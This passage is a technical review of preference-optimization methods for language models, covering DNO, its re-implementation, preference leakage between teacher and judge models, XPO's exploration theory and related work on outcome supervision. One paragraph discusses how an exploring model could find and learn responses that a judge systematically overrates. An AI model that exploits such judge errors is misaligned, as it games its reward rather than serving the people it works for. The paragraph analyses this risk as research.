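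Scoring the answers also brings back the restriction that DNO was meant to remove. The scores rank the six answers to a prompt, apart from ties, so the new pairs for that prompt can never form a cycle.

Rosset and colleagues suggest that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the Nash equilibrium. An experiment in *COMAL* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this when preferences are circular. Each round of ordinary DPO settled almost entirely on one response, and the next round switched to whatever beat it, because the new comparisons favored that response. DNO's ranking by win rate and short training might dampen these switches, but its published experiments don't test that.

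### The Orca-2.5 experiments

Rosset and colleagues reported their results in April 2024. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Orca-2.5 and split the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, one for each round. The table shows percentage win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and an AI judge scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
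|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.76 | 6.99 | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Offline DPO, 4 epochs | 19.49 | 18.22 | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's answer always preferred, 3 rounds | 16.18 | 16.13 | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| DNO's pairs pooled, 1 epoch | 18.58 | 18.28 | 1,907 | 7.70 |
| DNO, 3 rounds | 22.59 | 24.97 | 2,228 | 7.48 |
| DNO, ten times the data, 6 rounds | 33.05 | 34.38 | 2,683 | 6.97 |

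DNO beat offline DPO by 3.1 points with length control and 6.8 without. For the pooled run, the group shuffled together the pairs from all three rounds of DNO and trained the starting model on them in one go. The resulting model scored four length-controlled points below DNO, which suggests that training in rounds helps beyond supplying better pairs. But the rounds also reset the reference model, so DNO's loss didn't keep the later models close to the starting one. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this reset from any other benefit of training in rounds.

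A rule of always preferring GPT-4 Turbo's answer did worse. By the third round, the model in training had beaten GPT-4 Turbo's answer in 64% of DNO's new pairs, and the rule labels such pairs backwards.

The abstract describes the largest run as an improvement from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is a raw win rate and the 33% is length-controlled. The gain was 27.4 points in raw win rate and 22.3 points in length-controlled win rate, which was still the best result for a model of this size at the time. The run used 600,000 prompts and cost about $40,000 per round for sampling and scoring, or roughly $240,000 in total before the cost of training.

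Other measures were less favorable. In the three-round run, the average answer grew from 162 words to 671 after the first round, then fell to 361 after the second. Rosset and colleagues think this spike reflects computation wasted on "a spurious signal". Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 0.635 to 0.542 over the three rounds, although the average score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose from 0.652 to 0.675.

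The largest run ended with almost the same MT-Bench score as the starting model. Between the second and sixth rounds, its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate more than doubled, from 14.61 to 33.05, while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 6.97. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many questions. But AlpacaEval was very close to the training signal, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote the teacher's answers, scored the training data, served as the opponent and judged the result.

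### An independent re-implementation

In November 2026, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues published what they believe is the first independent re-implementation of DNO, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They ran the experiments in 2024 at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, working from the published description. They applied three rounds of DNO to two models already tuned to follow instructions, with GPT-4o as the teacher. GPT-4o was also the AlpacaEval judge and the opponent in the results below, so the figures aren't comparable with those for Orca-2.5.

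| Model and training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, starting model | 31.71 | 35.51 | 2,237 |
| Llama, offline DPO | 37.02 | 37.58 | 2,173 |
| Llama, DNO scored by GPT-4o | 45.32 | 48.26 | 3,786 |
| Llama, DNO scored by Llama 3.1 70B | 40.13 | 47.45 | 3,185 |
| Mistral 7B, starting model | 6.77 | 5.47 | 1,375 |
| Mistral, offline DPO | 7.05 | 5.85 | 1,465 |
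| Mistral, DNO scored by GPT-4o | 18.44 | 18.53 | 7,506 |
| Mistral, DNO scored by Mistral Large 2 | 16.30 | 17.81 | 7,699 |

The gains show that the procedure can raise AlpacaEval scores on models other than Orca-2.5. When a larger open-weight model of the same family did the scoring instead of GPT-4o, Llama kept 62% of its length-controlled gain and Mistral kept 82%. Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the sixth answer in those runs, so they claim only that the scoring doesn't require GPT-4o.

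DNO's lead over offline DPO is harder to interpret because the two methods trained on different data. Offline DPO used UltraFeedback's original answers, from a pool of older models, while DNO used new answers from GPT-4o and from the model itself. A fairer comparison would train offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round with the same number of updates. Tsai and colleagues list this among the controls they did not run.

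They also tested changes to the procedure on Llama. The length-controlled win rate was 6 to 10 points lower when they left out GPT-4o's answers, always treated those answers as preferred, kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won, or stopped reusing pairs from earlier rounds. Varying the number of samples per prompt between one and seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points, and varying the required score gap between one and five changed it by at most 2.4.

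Much of the evidence for the first group of effects depends on the length correction. Leaving out GPT-4o's answers lowered the length-controlled score by 6.9 points but the raw score by only 0.9, and the full procedure produced the longest answers in that comparison, averaging 5,324 characters. Tsai and colleagues haven't checked whether the correction works for answers this long.

They also trained every configuration only once. Two of their runs used the same two-point gap but different scripts and training limits, and scored 43.9 and 37.7. The smaller effects of removing a part are about as large as that difference, so the ranking of the parts is tentative.

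### Judges that favor their own students

Both DNO studies used the same model as teacher and judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can distort a comparison. They trained copies of a model on the same 30,000 prompts, with answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, and then had the teachers judge the students against each other. For each pair of students, their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under the pair's two teachers. If each student won 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score would be 20%, because 60% is a fifth higher than the 50% average.

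For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' series, and to 2.8% when the judges came from older series. But students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias.

The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. Part of the bias seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

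Tsai and colleagues cite the figure of about 24% as a warning about their own results, but it comes from students that learned to imitate the teacher's answers. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only judged pairs of the student's own answers and the student trained with DPO. DNO lies between these cases. It uses DPO's loss, but in Tsai and colleagues' GPT-4o runs, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer in 23% to 67% of each round's new pairs.

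Some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect a closer resemblance to GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues used no judge from outside the GPT family and collected no human preferences, so their results can't show how much of the improvement people would notice.

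## Seeking out new responses: Exploratory Preference Optimization

A model that learns only from its own samples mostly trains on responses it already tends to give. DNO addressed this by adding GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) is for a developer who has a judge but no stronger model to supply answers, and who wants to find good responses that the starting model almost never gives.

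### How much there is to explore

With a fixed dataset, the question is whether those particular data cover a good policy. A learner that gathers its own data can ask whether any dataset could cover everything it might do. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call this property of a task coverability. For responses to a single prompt, the coefficient is

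$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)=\min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \max_{y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where μ ranges over all possible data distributions, including ones that nobody would know how to collect. In a multi-step task, the probability of reaching a state and taking an action there replaces the probability of a response.

The coefficient also equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives that response. If each of four policies always gives its own distinct response, the coefficient is 4. If all four give the same response 70% of the time and their own distinct responses otherwise, it is 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.9. The coefficient falls as the policies overlap more, because there is less to explore.

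The paper shows that low coverability is enough for an existing algorithm, GOLF, to learn efficiently. In each round, GOLF keeps every value function that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data so far, picks the one that predicts the most reward from the starting state, and acts on it. This optimistic choice is the reverse of the pessimistic method for fixed data, which used the lowest value. If the prediction is correct, the learner collects the reward, and if not, the new data help rule out that value function.

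Over T rounds of H steps each, GOLF's total shortfall from the best policy grows only as H√(C_cov·T), up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. GOLF doesn't need to be given the ideal distribution μ. The proof assumes that applying the Bellman equation to any of the available functions gives another available function, and Xie, Foster and their co-authors don't know whether exploration would still be efficient without this assumption.

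"Exploratory Preference Optimization" also proves that single-policy concentrability, which is enough for χPO, is not enough for exploration. The best policy itself generates a distribution that covers it, so such a distribution always exists, however hard that policy is to find.

### Why sampling from the model can fail

In the XPO paper, Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can miss a good response for a very long time. Online DPO samples two responses from the current model, has a judge compare them, retrains on all the pairs so far and repeats. The counterexample has only two possible responses. The familiar one has reward ½ and the rare one has reward 1, but the reference model gives the rare one with probability e^(−1/(8β)). Training can choose only between the reference model and the best policy.

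Almost every pair consists of two copies of the familiar response. Such a pair gives the same DPO loss for both policies, so training may leave the model unchanged, and the next pair is likely to be uninformative too. There is a roughly 37% chance that this continues for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds and that the model stays at least ⅛ below the best penalized reward throughout.

At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds of one pair each. The number falls quickly as β grows, to about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and six at β = 0.05, and the proof only works for β below about 0.087. The problem is serious for a developer who wants to let the model move far from its starting point, but the result does not cover the common setting of β = 0.1.

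### The loss and the sampling rule

XPO changes one line of online DPO's loss and draws the pairs differently. In each round, the current model writes one response and the reference model writes the other, ỹ. After the judge has compared them, training minimizes

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{i+}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{i-}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i-}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

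over all the pairs so far. The second sum is DPO's loss. The first is the exploration bonus, which lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, with a strength set by α. At the end, the developer keeps the round's model that does best on validation data.

In the two-response example with β = 0.01, the first pair will probably still be two copies of the familiar response. But the log-probability of that response is about 0 under the reference model and about −37.5 under the best policy, so any positive α makes XPO switch to the best policy after one round. With more policies to choose from, the bonus could instead shift probability to a bad response. The model would then generate that response, the judge would usually prefer the reference model's answer, and DPO's loss would make the bad response less likely again.

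Drawing one response in each pair from the reference model matters for the theory. Xie and colleagues say that drawing both from the current model can make exploration fail at small β, even when the reference model covers good responses well. Another fixed model or a random mixture of the models from earlier rounds can take the reference model's place in sampling the pair.

### How DPO estimates the optimal value function

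Lowering the probability of familiar responses looks like a crude way to add variety. To see why it amounts to optimism, treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state *s*. Let V\*(s) be the highest penalized reward obtainable from *s*, and let Q\*(s, a) be the highest obtainable after adding token *a*. Adding a token always leads to the same next state *s*′, so Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′). The best policy tilts the reference model's token probabilities toward Q\*:

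$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

Now add this up over all the tokens of a response. The value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x).$$

This is the formula DPO is based on, with V\*(x) in place of β log Z(x). Any other policy corresponds to a different value function, and the right-hand side then gains an extra term, the sum of that function's Bellman errors along the response. DPO fits the left-hand side to the preferences, which pushes these errors toward zero. In this sense, it estimates Q\* without a separate network. Rafailov and colleagues made this observation for text in 2024, and Xie and colleagues extended it to every task with deterministic transitions.

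The formula can also be solved for the value:

$$V^*(x)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Replacing π\* with a candidate policy π and averaging over responses from the reference model gives the value that the candidate implies. The rewards and reference probabilities are the same for every candidate, so the candidate that gives these responses the lowest average log-probability implies the highest value. With β = 0.1, halving the probability of every reference response raises the implied value by about 0.07. Among policies that fit the preferences about equally well, the bonus therefore selects the one with the highest implied value. GOLF selects in the same way but needs an intractable search, whereas XPO only adds a term to a loss.

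### What the guarantee requires

The theorem measures success by J_β, the average reward minus the KL penalty. After *T* pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ (V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}.$$

Here *R* is the range of the rewards, and *V* bounds the size of β log(π/π_ref) for every policy and response. Earlier guarantees for online training depended on a coefficient that measures how well the reference model covers other policies, which can be as large as e^(V/β). In the two-response example, coverability is at most 2, no matter how rare the good response is.

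It isn't clear that coverability is small for a real language model. In general, it is at most the number of possible responses and at most e^(V/β), which is e^100 for V = 1 and β = 0.01. The coefficient is smaller if the policies overlap, but a large network can learn to give almost any response to a prompt, so the sum of highest probabilities could be huge. The theorem's choice of α also depends on this unknown coefficient.

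The theorem requires that the policy class contain the best penalized policy and that transitions be deterministic. Text generation meets the second condition, but a conversation with a user whose replies may vary does not. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The bonus makes the loss non-convex even for very simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β approaches zero, where exploration is supposed to help most.

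Finally, the error contains the same factor e^(2*R*) as χPO's, so increasing the reward range by 1 multiplies the number of pairs needed by e⁴, or about 55. Xie and colleagues called this exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

### Removing the exponential

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this scaling can be avoided. They trace it to comparing new responses with much weaker ones. Suppose the reference model's response has a reward of 0 and two new responses have rewards of 5 and 6. The new responses beat the reference response 99.3% and 99.75% of the time, and it takes about 2,000 comparisons of each to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence. If the two new responses are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and around 15 comparisons are enough. XPO's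 sampling rule therefore yields less and less information as the model improves.

Their method, SE-POPO, periodically replaces the opponent with the policy learned so far. Its bonus favors policies that could be likely to beat this opponent, whereas XPO's favors a high implied reward. The number of samples needed grows as R⁷ instead of exponentially. Increasing the reward range from 5 to 6 multiplies R⁷ by about 3.6 and XPO's e^(4*R*) by about 55. The main proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in a known set of features, though an appendix extends it to more general models. Chen and colleagues ran a version without the part of the bonus that would require sampling new responses during each update. They prove that leaving it out has little effect when β is very small.

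They also tested the choice of opponent using ordinary iterative DPO, which works like online DPO but gathers a large batch of pairs in each round. After three rounds, the model's win rate against the starting model was 91.2% when both responses in each pair came from the latest model and 89.4% when one came from the reference model. The gap is small but in the direction their theory predicts.

### Do such bonuses explore?

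Li, Oh and Li (2025), from Xie's own department at Wisconsin, raise a different objection in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. They examine the general method behind several exploration bonuses, which fits a reward function to the preferences while also making the best achievable penalized reward as high as possible. They prove that with the usual KL penalty, this method leads to the same policies as having no bonus at all.

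This is because adding a constant to every reward raises the best achievable value without changing the predicted preferences or the policy. With some other penalties, such as one based on the Hellinger distance, the recipe does have an effect, but it favors responses the reference model already gives often.

This problem affects the recipe more than XPO. XPO adds the log-probability of reference responses to the loss, and Li and colleagues count this term among the valid special cases of their framework. XPO avoids the problem because it measures the implied value relative to the rewards of the reference model's responses, so adding a constant to every reward makes no difference.

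Their most useful experiment used tasks where exploration should matter. They took about 17,000 math problems, removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two tries, and trained on the remaining 12,000. On three math benchmarks, models trained with DPO solved an average of 56.9% of problems within 16 tries, while models trained with three versions of their own bonus solved 61.9% to 62.8%. They did not include XPO in this comparison.

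### The evidence for XPO

In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on example answers. They ran three rounds with two responses per prompt and compared the result with iterative DPO. XPO scored 29.35 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions. A model trained on four times as many responses, built by the team whose training pipeline they used, scored 31.7 and 23.1. On the math problems of GSM8K, XPO raised accuracy from 73.5% to 76.0%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 72.9%.

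Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues later ran XPO themselves, also for three rounds. The AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled win rates.

| Test | Iterative DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.33 | 29.35 |
| Xie and colleagues, Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 36.10 | 38.23 |
| Chen and colleagues, MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 |
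| Chen and colleagues, win rate on held-out prompts | 72.37 | 73.01 |
| Li and colleagues, Mistral, win rate on held-out prompts | 78.42 | 79.71 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, win rate on held-out prompts | 73.11 | 72.40 |

XPO is ahead in five of the seven rows, but never by much. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates on the chat benchmarks by 3 to 4 points, which is more than any gap in the table. Chen and colleagues also found that XPO's answers averaged 2,346 characters, against 2,257 for iterative DPO. They attribute the extra length to the bonus, since a longer response usually has a lower probability. Their own SE-POPO scored 40.12 on AlpacaEval and 8.39 on MT-Bench, but also produced longer answers.

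The original experiment was also a weak test of the theory. It used β = 0.1, where the negative result about online DPO doesn't apply. Both responses came from the current model, although Xie and colleagues warn against this at small β. The bonus was tiny, with α = 0.00001 in the first round and half that in the second. They switched it off in the third, so any advantage of the final model must come from the effects of the first two rounds. None of these studies tested XPO in the case it was designed for, where β is small and there is a good response that the starting model almost never gives.

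### Superhuman responses and the role of β

Xie and colleagues hope that exploration could eventually lead to "novel, potentially super-human capabilities". They argue that recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, for example when checking a proof. A model that keeps proposing new answers and learning from judgments of them could gradually move beyond what people can do.

To find new responses, the model must be able to move away from the reference model, so the paper concentrates on small values of β. It also describes the choice of β as "important for safety and reliability", since the penalty keeps the model close to behavior developers already know. The experiments don't measure what is lost when the penalty is weak.

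Part of the risk comes from the judge. New comparisons can correct errors in the reward inferred during training, but not the judge's own consistent errors. If a judge overrates some unfamiliar kind of response, a model that explores is more likely to find it and learn to give it. The theory rules this out by assuming that the judge's preferences follow the true reward.

### From preferences to reasoning

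Xie's later work applies the same ideas to models that reason through a problem in steps. Such a model can learn from outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, or from process supervision, which rewards each step. Process supervision is labor-intensive because somebody has to assess the steps. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether it lets a model learn from less data.

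The usual reason to think so is coverage. Suppose a policy picks option A in each of 20 steps, while A appears half the time at each step in the data. Each choice is only twice as likely under the policy as in the data, but the whole sequence of 20 choices is about a million times as likely. Outcome supervision seems to require coverage of whole sequences because the reward is given for the whole sequence.

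Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of individual steps is enough. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals, then passes the data to any algorithm that needs step-by-step rewards. With *n* recorded sequences of *H* steps, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

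where C_sa is the step-level coverage coefficient and |𝓡| is the number of reward functions considered. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data only by a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. The result extends to preferences and gives DPO a better guarantee.

The gain depends on different histories leading to the same state. In ordinary text generation, the state is the entire text so far, so covering the last step means covering the whole response. Xie and colleagues had already noted in the XPO paper that step-level and sequence-level coverability are equal in this case. For a language model, the theorem still implies that outcome supervision isn't much harder than process supervision, but it doesn't reduce the problem of poor coverage.

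Jia and colleagues also study the common shortcut of estimating a reward for each step from the final outcomes of many attempts. They prove that a step's advantage under any policy, meaning how much better the step is than that policy's average choice at that point, can serve as this reward. Using the Q-function instead can lead to a worse policy.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, again including Xie, turned the Q\* reading of DPO into a training method for tasks where a program can check the answer. The method, TBRM, treats the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for each possible next token, as Q-values. It then minimizes the average of

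$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+V(x)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

where V(x), computed from the logits for the first token, estimates the value of the prompt in units of β. The expression in brackets is zero for the best policy, by the same formula that underlies DPO. DPO compares two responses so that the unknown value cancels, while TBRM estimates the value and needs only one response per prompt.

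The standard methods for this kind of training are PPO, which usually trains a second network to predict rewards, and GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. TBRM needs neither the second network nor the group of responses. Yuan and colleagues prove that it can learn from data generated by any policy, provided the model can represent the solution. In their 2025 experiments on six math benchmarks, TBRM's average score was 1.3 points higher than GRPO's. It also outperformed PPO while using 22.5% less training time and 33% less GPU memory.

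Lianfa Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, independently tested TBRM on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Plain TBRM's updates varied a lot from one batch to the next. Li reduced this variation by sampling several responses to each prompt and subtracting from each response's error the average error of the others, which cancels V(x) much as DPO does. The modified method solved 84% of the puzzles within 16 tries, compared with 74% for a standard method that applies the same kind of averaging to rewards, but it loses TBRM's advantage of needing only one response per prompt.
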